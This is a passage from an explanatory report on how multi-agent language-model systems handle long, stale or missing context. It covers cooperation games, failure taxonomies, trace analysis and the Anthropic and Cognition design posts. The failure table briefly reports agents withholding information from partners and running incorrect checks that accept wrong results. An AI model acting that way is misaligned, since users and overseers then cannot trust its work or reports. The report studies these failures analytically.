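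The effect of context length is harder to isolate in long debates. Li and colleagues' GPT-4.1 groups did worse after 20 rounds of discussion than after 15, but the agents also had five more rounds to persuade one another to choose the wrong option. A test of length alone would give an agent the same arguments in a short transcript and a padded one.

### When a full history does little harm

By contrast, the scheduling organiser did almost as well with its full message history as with only the relevant conversation. Several differences between the tasks help to explain this.

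The history was probably short, at roughly 8,000 tokens for 20 conversations and the instructions, compared with 113,000 in Chroma's chat histories. This estimate assumes that the smallest memory limit in the experiment, 375 tokens, held about one conversation. The history's short length can't be the only reason, since the maths problems caused trouble at 8,000 tokens too. But those problems were hard to tell apart, whereas it was clear which meeting the organiser was working on and it needed only the replies about that meeting, so the surrounding text was easy to rule out despite being similar in kind.

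The model also mattered. The organiser ran on gpt-5.6-terra, a 2026 model, while most of the large losses above occurred in small or older models. But the same model did badly as the invitee, which has to collect its promises from every conversation and compare them.

A developer could therefore reasonably keep everything if the text is short, the model is strong and each decision depends on one clearly labelled part. I would be much less confident about keeping a long log in which several messages resemble the relevant one. The companies' figures give little help. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for four recent Chinese models and found only scores for programming and agent tasks, with none of the standard long-context tests. Their own experiments stop at 64,000 tokens, a small part of a million-token window.

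### The same text, different views

These results imply that two agents can disagree about a fact even if their contexts are identical. In the table of maths problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 49 of 50 problems from the middle of the long prompt and MiMo-v2-Flash solved 4. If both received the same 50 problems, one model was right and the other wrong on at least 45 of them. (DeepSeek's prompt was slightly shorter, at 60,000 tokens.)

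Suppose several agents each have agent C's context, messages 6 to 60, with Friday near the start and the correction to Wednesday near the middle. An agent that uses the middle of a text well will plan for Wednesday, but one that uses it badly may overlook the correction and plan for Friday. Another, with the caution that Chroma saw in Claude models, might say that it can't tell which day is right and ask. With only 55 short messages, a current model would probably choose Wednesday, but it could overlook the correction in a log of several thousand.

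This is an inference, because the experiments tested models separately and never compared what two cooperating agents took from the same long exchange. If it is right, software that confirms that every agent has received every message can't detect the disagreement. Asking each agent to write down the deadline before it starts work, then comparing the answers, could reveal it.

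## Experiments with language models that remember more or fewer rounds of a game

A longer context can also change how an agent treats its partners, even if the agent reads every line correctly. If a partner defects once in a repeated game, an agent that sees the last two rounds loses the defection from its context after two rounds, while an agent that sees the last 80 keeps it for 80. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested how this affects cooperation between language models. (They are a different team from the ones behind Concord and Silo-Bench, whose first authors are also called Liu.)

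### Seven models and four games

The experiment covered seven open-weight models, and all the agents in a game used the same model. Before each round, an agent was given the rules, told that there was a 99% chance of another round, and shown the results of the most recent rounds. The number of rounds shown was 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. The agent wrote out its reasoning and then chose its action. Games lasted up to 500 rounds, with three runs for each setting. The agents couldn't send each other messages, so the only way to end a streak of mutual defection was to cooperate first and risk losing points.

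One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, mutual cooperation earns each player 10 points and mutual defection 4, but defecting against a cooperator can earn 20. In the public goods game, three players each start with one point and either keep it or put it into a pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a player who contributes loses half a point and each of the others gains half a point. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that amount plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Only naming 5 counts as cooperation.

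The table shows how often agents cooperated with 2 rounds visible, then with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100%, 100% | 74.0%, 53.0% | 70.3%, 35.3% | 51.2%, 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1%, 20.6% | 43.5%, 5.2% | 42.0%, 2.7% | 28.7%, 3.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100%, 100% | 75.4%, 4.0% | 92.8%, 12.6% | 92.7%, 7.3% |
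| Llama-3.3-70B | 100%, 100% | 99.8%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 50.8%, 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100%, 100% | 82.6%, 45.8% | 99.2%, 100% | 45.0%, 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9%, 85.3% | 74.9%, 50.3% | 25.2%, 16.6% | 37.8%, 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100%, 100% | 99.2%, 97.9% | 88.9%, 8.0% | 98.0%, 98.3% |

Liu and colleagues found a decline in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The declines range from 3 percentage points, for Mistral in the trust game, to 85, for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round at every memory length from 1 to 80, so the same model can be steady in one game and decline sharply in another.

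Agents usually cooperated more with a short history than with none. Gemma cooperated in 2.7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw no past rounds, and in 100% when it saw one. Where longer histories reduced cooperation, they also lowered the agents' payoffs. Gemma's average payoff in the trust game fell from 8.59 points with 2 rounds visible to 5.19 with 80, not far above the 4 points that constant mutual defection would give.

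Some of the averages combine runs with very different results. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34.2% of the time in the traveller's dilemma at length 40, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. Three runs with rates of about 100%, 1% and 1% would give those figures. With so few runs, the exact rates in such settings mean little, but the large declines in the public goods and trust games are mostly far bigger than the variation between runs.

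### A window of 2 against a window of 80

The experiment most relevant to this report paired agents that saw the last 2 rounds with agents that saw the last 80. Both received the same results after each round. The standard prompt gives the number of rounds an agent can see but not the number its partner can see, so neither agent could allow for the difference. The table shows cooperation rates in the trust game for the five models tested.

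| Model | Both see 2 | Both see 80 | Unequal pair: sees 2 | Unequal pair: sees 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 38.0% | 17.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.2% | 2.0% | 32.3% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 40.7% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 6.1% | 32.2% | 12.9% |

In pairs with unequal memories, the long-memory agent always cooperated less than its partner, by between 10 points for Mistral and 28 for Llama-4-Scout. Except with Mistral, the short-memory agent cooperated less than it did with another short-memory agent, and the long-memory agent cooperated slightly more than it did with another long-memory agent. Replacing one short-memory agent with a long-memory one always reduced the pair's overall cooperation rate by more than half as much as replacing both.

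Part of the gap could come from the players' roles, because the printed rules of the trust game give the two players different payoffs and the short-memory agent was always player 1. But the paper lists a few average payoffs slightly above 10, which a pair can't reach under the printed rules, so the software may have applied the same payoff rules to both players.

The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same payoffs. In this game, Liu and colleagues replaced short-memory agents with long-memory ones, one at a time.

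| Model | All see 2 | One sees 80 | Two see 80 | All see 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.5% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 28.2% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

A single long-memory agent clearly lowered contributions in groups of GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral. Contributions also fell in Gemma groups, but by less than the variation between runs. Llama-3.3 groups didn't change, and Llama-4-Scout groups contributed more with one or two long-memory members than with none. Liu and colleagues describe distrust as spreading through the group, which fits the results for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral but not for the other three models.

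The individual rates show who paid for it. In the GPT-OSS-20B groups with two long-memory agents, the remaining short-memory agent contributed in 37.7% of rounds and the other two in 5.0%. A player's average payoff is half the sum of the three rates, plus one minus its own rate. That comes to 0.86 points per round for the short-memory agent, which is less than the 1.00 it would have earned if nobody had ever contributed. The long-memory agents earned 1.19. If all three had short memories, each would earn 1.24, and if all three had long ones, about 1.11. (The last figure is uncertain. The same setting had a contribution rate of only 5.2% in the main experiment, which would give 1.03.)

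A developer who controlled only the short-memory agent would therefore have a reason to lengthen its window, even though the group earns more when every window is short. In Lipowski and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the player with the shorter memory cooperated less and earned more. Both results are compatible with Press and Dyson's theorem.

The records in these contexts stay accurate however long an agent keeps them, so they are not stale in the sense used so far. If a partner defected in round 12, that remains true in later rounds, but the conclusion that the partner will defect again may be out of date. The experiment also varies only how many rounds the context windows hold. Every agent saw every result when it happened, so the findings don't extend to agents that missed a message or hold a wrong summary of it.

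### Why a long record does harm

A longer window is more likely to contain a defection. Suppose each of two players defects by accident in 1% of rounds. The chance that at least one defection is visible in a window of $k$ rounds is

$$1-0.99^{2k},$$

which is 4% for 2 rounds and 80% for 80. (The 1% is only an illustration.) An agent that punishes any defection it can see would seldom do so with the short window and would do so most of the time with the long one. Its punishments would then enter the record too.

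The agents' written reasoning fits this account. In the trust game, a Gemma agent that could see 2 rounds switched to cooperation to break up a run of defections. In round 256, a Gemma agent that could see 80 rounds noted that its partner always defected and decided to keep defecting too. A GPT-OSS-20B agent that could see 20 rounds decided to contribute to the public pool only after both other agents had contributed in the same round. If all three agents follow that rule after a round with no contributions, nobody contributes again.

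Long text can also make a model less accurate, so the decline might have come from the record's length rather than its content. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows cooperation in the trust game, with the ordinary 2-round results in the last row.

| Rounds in the prompt | Gemma | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3 | Llama-4-Scout | Mistral |
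|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real | 9.5% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 34.8% |
| 40 invented, 40 real | 10.6% | 13.5% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 28.5% |
| 70 invented, 10 real | 46.0% | 26.4% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| 78 invented, 2 real | 84.0% | 36.3% | 97.4% | 87.9% | 45.4% |
| 2 real only | 51.2% | 28.7% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 37.8% |

Length alone can't explain the collapse, since the first four rows have equally long histories. All five models also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with no older rounds, so besides removing the bad rounds, the invented record gave the agents evidence that cooperation was working, and they acted on it. A long history can therefore support or undermine cooperation, depending on how the early rounds went.

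The test does not show whether the prompt's length has any effect. A prompt with 2 real rounds and neutral padding would show this. Nobody should use an invented record as a remedy, because an agent that believed it would keep trusting a partner who was exploiting it.

Models also differ in how much past defection reduces their cooperation. In the traveller's dilemma, Liu and colleagues compared invented histories of pure cooperation with ones that mixed rounds of full cooperation and full defection. When the history ended with 2 real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of rounds after the purely cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. Gemma's rate fell only from 99.0% to 94.5%.

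### Agents that don't write out their reasoning

In another set of runs, agents were prompted to give only their action, with no written reasoning. At length 80, cooperation was higher than with written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 4 and equal in 7. The largest difference was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3 cooperated in every round without written reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the harm done by a long history, because an agent that lists past defections finds it easier to justify another.

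Some of these agents seem to have ignored the history. Without written reasoning, Llama-3.3 cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, even when it saw no history. At nearly every history length, Gemma named 5 almost every time in the traveller's dilemma and never contributed to the public pool. A long history doesn't affect an agent with a fixed habit, so the agent can't learn from it either. These agents played only copies of themselves, so one that always cooperated could never be exploited.

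The exception was length 3, where Gemma's contribution rate jumped from zero to 79.2%, close to its rate with reasoning. Other models showed similar jumps at that length, which suggests that those runs used a different prompt by mistake.

Even when told not to explain their choices, the two GPT-OSS models still declined as the history grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 96.8% at a history length of 2 to 25.3% at a length of 80. However, OpenAI trained both models to reason before answering, so they may still have reasoned when asked for only an action.

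### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues suspected that agents keep cooperating when they reason more about future rounds than past ones. As a first check, they counted two kinds of terms in more than 378,000 pieces of reasoning: forward-looking terms, such as "future", "signal" and "mutual benefit", and history-following terms, such as "risk", "retaliate" and "pattern". At length 80, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the terms counted in the combinations that kept cooperating and 34% in those where cooperation declined.

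In a second count, defensive words didn't become more common. For GPT-OSS-20B, they fell from 14.4 per thousand words at length 2 to 12.9 at length 80, while cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of cooperative intent without a rise in suspicion.

These counts are a poor measure of intent. An agent that has decided to cooperate will naturally write "mutual cooperation", so the ratio partly reflects the decision it is supposed to explain. The lists also ignore context. "Consistently" counts as history-following even when a Llama-4-Scout agent writes that both players have consistently cooperated, and "optimal" counts as cooperative even if the optimal move is to defect.

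In a more serious test, they intervened by training Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, then had it play all four games. At length 80, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveller's dilemma. At some other lengths in the traveller's dilemma, cooperation still collapsed in 12% to 25% of runs.

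Liu and colleagues chose the training examples for their reasoning and not for the action that followed, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have simply learned to cooperate. This is more likely for two of the three new games, because the printed rules give the cooperative action the same label, A0, as in the training game. In the traveller's dilemma the label is A3, so that result is better evidence that the model learned something more general. Playing the trained model against an opponent that always defects would help show which it learned, because a model that looks ahead should stop cooperating, while one that has only learned to cooperate would continue.

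### Students who saw up to four rounds

People also cooperate less when they see more of the past, according to an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite as a parallel. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students played the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Partners changed at random every round and stayed anonymous, so students couldn't rely on their own memories. Instead, the screen showed each student what had happened in their last few rounds with the current partner. The number of rounds shown varied by session, from zero to four, and was the same for everyone in a session.

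Cooperation in the second half of the game was highest with two rounds of history, at about 60%, and was about 10% with no history. Ma and colleagues report that cooperation with two rounds differed significantly from cooperation with zero or four rounds, but they don't report a significant difference from one or three.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that students reacted more strongly to a partner's past defections than to past cooperation, so a longer mixed record made them less willing to cooperate, but a longer record of unbroken cooperation made them cooperate more reliably. In the formula the researchers fitted to the results, a student who sees $L$ rounds of unbroken cooperation defects with probability $0.3^L$, which is 30% for one round, 9% for two and under 1% for four. If the partner defected in half of the visible rounds, the formula gives an 80% chance that the student cooperates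 when two rounds are visible and 76% when four are.

This resembles the results with invented histories, where a long clean record also helped. The parallel is limited, though, because four rounds is very short compared with 80, and the formula predicts a stable mix of strategies only for up to ten rounds. Players in each group also remembered the same number of rounds, so the students' results can't show what happens when one partner remembers more.

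### Older and newer models

An earlier experiment found that a longer history could make a model cooperate more, to its own detriment. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that always defected. Llama 2 started to defect consistently after 5 to 10 rounds. With only the last 10 rounds in its prompt, it kept defecting, which was the right response. With the full history, it soon began to cooperate again and cooperated in every round after about round 50.

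Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 leaned towards cooperation and was bad at using long prompts. The window's length made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5. Llama 2 seems to have failed to use the record, whereas the agents in *The Memory Curse* relied on it too heavily. The fixed opponent makes this difference easier to see, because when two copies of a model play each other, each copy's defections become part of the other's history, and a slight tendency to retaliate can grow into a collapse in cooperation.

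All seven models in Liu and colleagues' experiment were open-weight, and most were small by current standards. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in games between different models and between copies of the same model. When agents kept the same partner throughout, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma didn't depend on whether they saw 2, 3 or 4 past rounds.

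That is weak evidence against harm from long histories. In the main setting, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so games lasted five rounds on average and a window of 4 covered most of a typical game. The two projects also aren't independent, since Emanuel Tewolde and Vincent Conitzer worked on both. A stronger test would repeat the games between windows of 2 and 80 with current models over several hundred rounds.

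Agents did cooperate more with shorter windows when partners changed every round and each agent saw its new partner's record. Showing agents more detail didn't help. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, they averaged 0.32 when they saw only their partner's past rounds and 0.23 when they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners, though the margins of error overlap.

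Tewolde and colleagues also found that models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. A partner has no record only at the start of a game, so the difference may partly reflect how early in the game the agents met.

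## What traces and reports from working systems show

In the game experiments, the researchers chose how many rounds each agent could see, so they knew what information it had. People who study working systems usually start from a trace, which records the agents' messages and tool calls during one run. A trace shows what the agents did, but often not what text was in each model's context at the time.

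### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and labelled what went wrong. Two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents as managers, programmers and testers. Others solve maths problems or act as general assistants. Depending on the system, between 41% and 86.7% of tasks failed.

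Experts read 150 traces without a preset list of failure types, described the problems they saw and grouped the descriptions into types. Annotators then labelled traces independently and revised the definitions where they disagreed, until they reached a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model labelled the full collection. It matched the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. The kappa is more informative because most labels don't apply to most traces, so a model that always answered "no" would often be right.

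The resulting taxonomy, known as MAST, has 14 types in three categories.

| Category | Failure type | Share | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | breaks a stated requirement |
| | Disobeying its role | 1.5% | does another agent's job |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% | redoes finished work |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | disregards recent messages and returns to an earlier state |
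| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | continues after the task should have ended |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | 2.2% | starts the exchange again without good reason |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | goes ahead with unclear or incomplete data |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% | drifts away from the task |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% | doesn't pass on something a partner needs |
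| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | doesn't act on what a partner wrote |
| | Reasoning and action don't match | 13.2% | does something other than what it reasoned |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% | ends before the task is complete |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% | doesn't test its result properly |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% | accepts a wrong result |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures recorded, not of runs. They also depend on which systems the researchers included. As *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out, several misalignment labels can apply only if the agents communicate, so a system with little communication will have few of them. The traces come from models such as GPT-4o, so the shares may be quite different with current models.

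### A label is not a cause

An O'Reilly article gives a common reading of these results. It attributes 36.9% of failures to misalignment and explains them all by saying that agents "operate on inconsistent views of shared state". As a remedy, it recommends shared memory built on MongoDB, a database product.

The article cites a collection of more than 1,600 traces, but its 36.9% figure comes from a subset of 210. Across the full collection, the share is 32.3%.

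Few misalignment failures involve, by definition, information that one agent had and another didn't use. The most common type, at 41% of the category, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can happen even when the agent has current information or no partner. Task derailment and failing to ask for clarification make up another 44%. The only two types that do describe unused information, withholding it and ignoring another agent's input, together account for 2.7% of all failures.

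Cemri and colleagues list loss of conversation history, the label closest to stale and missing context, under system design rather than misalignment. Parakhin cites the study to support his caching method, but he mistakenly counts lost history in the 32.3% figure for misalignment.

Lost context may cause more than the 2.8% of failures attributed to it. An agent whose software has dropped the record of a finished step may well repeat it, and an annotator would then label the failure as repetition. The scheduling organiser in Sreedhar and colleagues' experiment made this kind of mistake when it proposed times that invitees had already rejected. Cemri and colleagues warn that when an agent lacks information, a partner may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the system may have mismanaged the context.

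Consider how the deadline example would look to an annotator. Message 30 moves the deadline to Wednesday, and in message 61 agent D reminds everybody that the work is due on Friday. "Ignoring another agent's input" seems the obvious label. But the same messages could appear in the trace for any of these reasons:

- The software never delivered message 30 to agent D.
- Message 30 arrived, but dropped out of the context before D wrote its reminder.
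- Both dates were in the context, and the model used the wrong one.

Agent D's problem was its old summary. Rewriting the summary would not help if a message had never arrived or the model had overlooked the correction.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relabels withheld information as "state desynchronization". Its example is a group of forecasting agents that settled on a midpoint between their estimates. Agents could do that even if they all had the same up-to-date evidence.

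*ToMAS* (2026) looked more directly for mistaken beliefs about partners. It searched traces labeled as misalignment for cases that depended on what an agent believed about its partner's state, and found only 39 in a pool that included 217 traces from MetaGPT alone. The cases had to be clear enough to serve as test questions, so this count is not an estimate of how common they are.

People who read the same trace may also disagree about what went wrong. *MAADBench* (2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which failures often had several plausible explanations. In *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 1,828 traces, including 1,048 from MAST's collection. Two people checked 45 of the 1,828 and found 21 further failures between them, but only five were noticed by both.

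Developers who build a system report different problems from those that researchers find in finished runs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classified problems that developers had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 63% of them belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing types, and a check of 50 individual reports gave a different result for 14 of them.

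### What a trace would have to record

To show whether stale or missing context caused a failure, a trace would need to contain the exact text sent to the model at each call, after any cutting or summarising. A log of the messages that agents sent isn't enough. The trace would also need to record which version of a source each tool result came from and every later change to that source, including changes by people. For each summary, it would need to record when the summary was written and which messages it covered. An engineer could then tell which version of a fact an agent had when it acted.

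In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan searched MAST's traces for cases in which an agent read a value and someone changed it before the agent finished its operation. Khan wrote a program to convert the tool calls in a public file of 1,242 traces into sequences of reads and writes, and it succeeded for 600 of them. A detector found no such cases in those 600.

The agents may still have been out of date at times. Few of the traces contained a value that one agent read and another could change, so the detector had little to find. It was also not designed to detect old summaries or messages that had dropped out of an agent's context. The same detector found outdated reads in 90 of 100 runs of a different system, in which a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace.

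Many of those may have been harmless. In one case, the executor had read a task to plan and execute the organisation of a file storage system, and the planner then changed the wording to "continue executing" it. The executor's copy was outdated, but the executor would probably have done much the same work with the new wording.

The last step is to test whether the fact affected the decision. Khan reran decisions that agents had made in two other workloads, once with the old value and once with the new, keeping the rest of the context unchanged. In these cases, the old value was blank because the agent had looked before anyone had written anything. The table shows how often the decision changed.

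| Agent's role | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, who assesses a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer, who resolves a support ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor, who writes a definition | 0 of 100 |

Without the shared document, the editor could still write its definition, but the reviewer had nothing to review. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and this variation could be mistaken for an effect of the new value. The editor's result suggests that it rarely affected the scoring. This method comes much closer to establishing a cause than labelling a trace does.

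*AgentFaultBench* (2026) kept more thorough records. For 1,927 of its 1,944 runs, they include the state of the data before and after the run and the order of reads and writes. In 1,404 of these runs, the agent read all its sources before it changed anything. In the other 523, it either read a source too late or never read it, and the count doesn't separate these two problems.

Companies can collect better records from their own products. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that users complained about agents missing obvious information. Until the developers added full tracing, they couldn't tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or had trouble with a tool. Anthropic also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions without reading the contents of conversations, to protect users' privacy. Outside researchers are therefore unlikely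 to get the full prompts they would need to check a company's explanation.

### Two posts in June 2025

The Anthropic post appeared on 13 June 2025, a day after Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published an apparently opposite recommendation. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Cognition co-founder Walden Yan (2025) argued that developers should normally avoid dividing work among agents that act in parallel.

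Yan's main example is a lead agent that has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. It asks one worker for a background with green pipes and another for a bird. The first worker builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves wrongly, and the lead has to combine the two. Yan argues that giving both workers the original request would not be enough, because in a real product the request develops over many messages and tool calls, any of which may affect what it means. His first principle is therefore to share full traces, not just individual messages.

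Full traces still don't solve the problem if the workers act at the same time. Neither can see the visual style that the other is choosing, so the bird may not match the background. From this comes the second principle, that actions contain unstated decisions and that conflicting decisions give bad results. The simplest design that follows both principles is a single agent that does one thing after another. For jobs too long for its context window, Yan proposes a separate model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. He admits that this is hard to get right. (As the compaction experiments showed, such summaries often drop instructions, so a single agent can lose context too.)

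Yan offered examples and Cognition's experience, but no measurements. One of his examples came from real programming tools, which used to have a large model describe an edit in words and a small model carry it out. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous descriptions, and by 2025 a single model more often did both steps.

Anthropic described a system for research instead of programming. A lead agent plans the work, starts three to five workers in parallel and writes the answer from their findings. Each worker has its own context window, so it can read a lot and pass on only what matters. On an internal test, this system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system succeeded by dividing the companies among its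 workers, while the single agent searched for them one at a time and failed.

The groups also used far more computing. According to Anthropic, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they spend enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of a public web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% therefore doesn't show that agents with separate contexts do better than a single agent with the same budget. Kim and colleagues kept budgets similar and found that groups did better only on some tasks.

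Anthropic's developers also encountered the Flappy Bird problem in practice. When an early lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To fix this, the developers had the lead give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. This gives workers more context, but much less than the full trace Yan recommends.

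The companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic wrote that groups of agents were a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context, including most programming. Yan approved of how Anthropic's Claude Code used workers at the time, mostly to answer well-defined questions while the main agent waited. He thought two such workers running in parallel might have given conflicting answers.

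### What changed by 2026

Yan was still arguing for single agents that autumn. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with him, compares passing context between agents to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost.

By April 2026, Yan had narrowed his position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reported that Cognition had several agents working together in its product, usually with only one changing the code. He thought agents that write in parallel still caused the old problems, and he called large unstructured groups of agents mostly a distraction.

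Contrary to the advice to share everything, Cognition found that a second agent reviewing Devin's code worked best with none of the coder's context. The reviewer starts from the changed code and looks up what else it needs. According to Yan, a reviewer without the user's instructions can question a mistake in them, such as a request for an insecure design, and a short context avoids the loss of accuracy that Chroma found in long ones. Devin still needs the full context to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Otherwise the agents might disobey the user or keep exchanging corrections indefinitely.

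Cognition still follows the first principle in another arrangement, where a cheaper model calls a stronger one for help. It gives the stronger model a copy of the cheaper model's full context, because the cheaper model might leave out something important if it selected what to share. Even the full context may lack a file that the cheaper model never opened. The stronger model tends to guess at the contents of such a file, so Cognition instructs it to tell the cheaper model to read the file and call again.

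How much context to share therefore depends on what the second agent is for. An adviser continuing the same work needs the history, but an independent checker may do better without it. This also fits Zhang and colleagues' legal reviews, where a lead agent that received only condensed reports often lacked one of two conflicting figures.

Anthropic has moved towards larger groups of agents for programming, at least in demonstrations. Yan cites the company's project in which many agents built a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. He objects that such projects have a simple test of success, which most software lacks. He also mentions a trial feature in which Anthropic's smaller models consult its larger ones, much like Cognition's arrangement.

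### Separate contexts, summaries and changed files

As Yan described Claude Code in June 2025, a worker's reading stayed out of the main agent's history, so the main agent could work longer before filling its context window. But the worker lacked the main agent's context, so it was used to answer questions and not to write code.

Devin now also has a manager agent that divides a large job among other Devins. Yan lists several faults that took special work to correct. Managers assumed the agents under them had the same information they had, and they gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well. An agent that discovered something useful to the others didn't tell the manager unless the developers had arranged for it to. Cognition is still working on all of these faults, and Yan describes how to get one agent's discovery to the others as an open problem.

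In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent saves its plan outside the context window at the start so that the plan isn't lost when the software truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. Workers can also save their full results as files and give the lead a short reference to them, which avoids copying long reports between agents. The lead can then check a detail that a condensed report left out, if it has a reason to open the file.

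In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent waited for each set of workers to finish before it continued. This simplified coordination, but the lead couldn't redirect a running worker, so a correction from the user would presumably have had to wait too. Anthropic expected that letting agents run independently would save time but make it harder to keep their information consistent.

Allowing only one agent to write prevents other agents from changing a file after that agent has read it, but the user or another program still can. Neither of Yan's posts describes how Devin would detect such a change.

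### Incidents with a documented cause

An incident report is useful evidence here only if someone could see what was in the agent's context or could reproduce the fault. Khan examined one such case in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. An open report in the project described updates to shared information that disappeared without an error message. Khan reproduced the loss with the project's own test and showed that a software fix prevented it. The cause is therefore clear, but the test doesn't show how often users lost information or whether the loss harmed them.

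Records of failures in everyday use are usually less specific. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 documented incidents from working systems, involving excessive token use, runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. An agent might retry endlessly because its software had removed the record of earlier attempts, or it might do so even with the full record in its context. Khan's main example, an agent that books a flight for the old date after the user has changed it, is invented, and he considers finding real traces of such errors an open research question.

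### Reports without a comparison group

Practitioners' reports are good evidence that a problem exists. They can show without a control group that Cognition's manager agents wrongly assumed shared knowledge, or that Anthropic's worker agents duplicated a search. Admissions of failure are also more credible than most claims in a company's blog. For example, Yan writes that one of Cognition's own models was too weak to identify when it should ask a stronger model for help.

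The reports are much weaker evidence about which design is better. Yan says the review agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. He gives no figure for a reviewer that had the coder's history, or for the coder rechecking its own work. Without those comparisons, his figures show that reviewing is worthwhile, but they don't show that a clean context helps. The models also improved between Yan's two posts, and he gives this as a reason he changed his view, so better models may explain some of the success he attributes to better arrangements.

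Willison (2025) wrote in *Anthropic*, a short blog post, that the company's detailed description of its system had ended his scepticism about multi-agent systems. The description explains how such a system can work, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself, on a private test.

Studies of traces can have the same gap. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignored a message in 30% of those runs, that would not be enough to show that ignoring messages caused the failures, because agents might have ignored messages just as often in the runs that succeeded.

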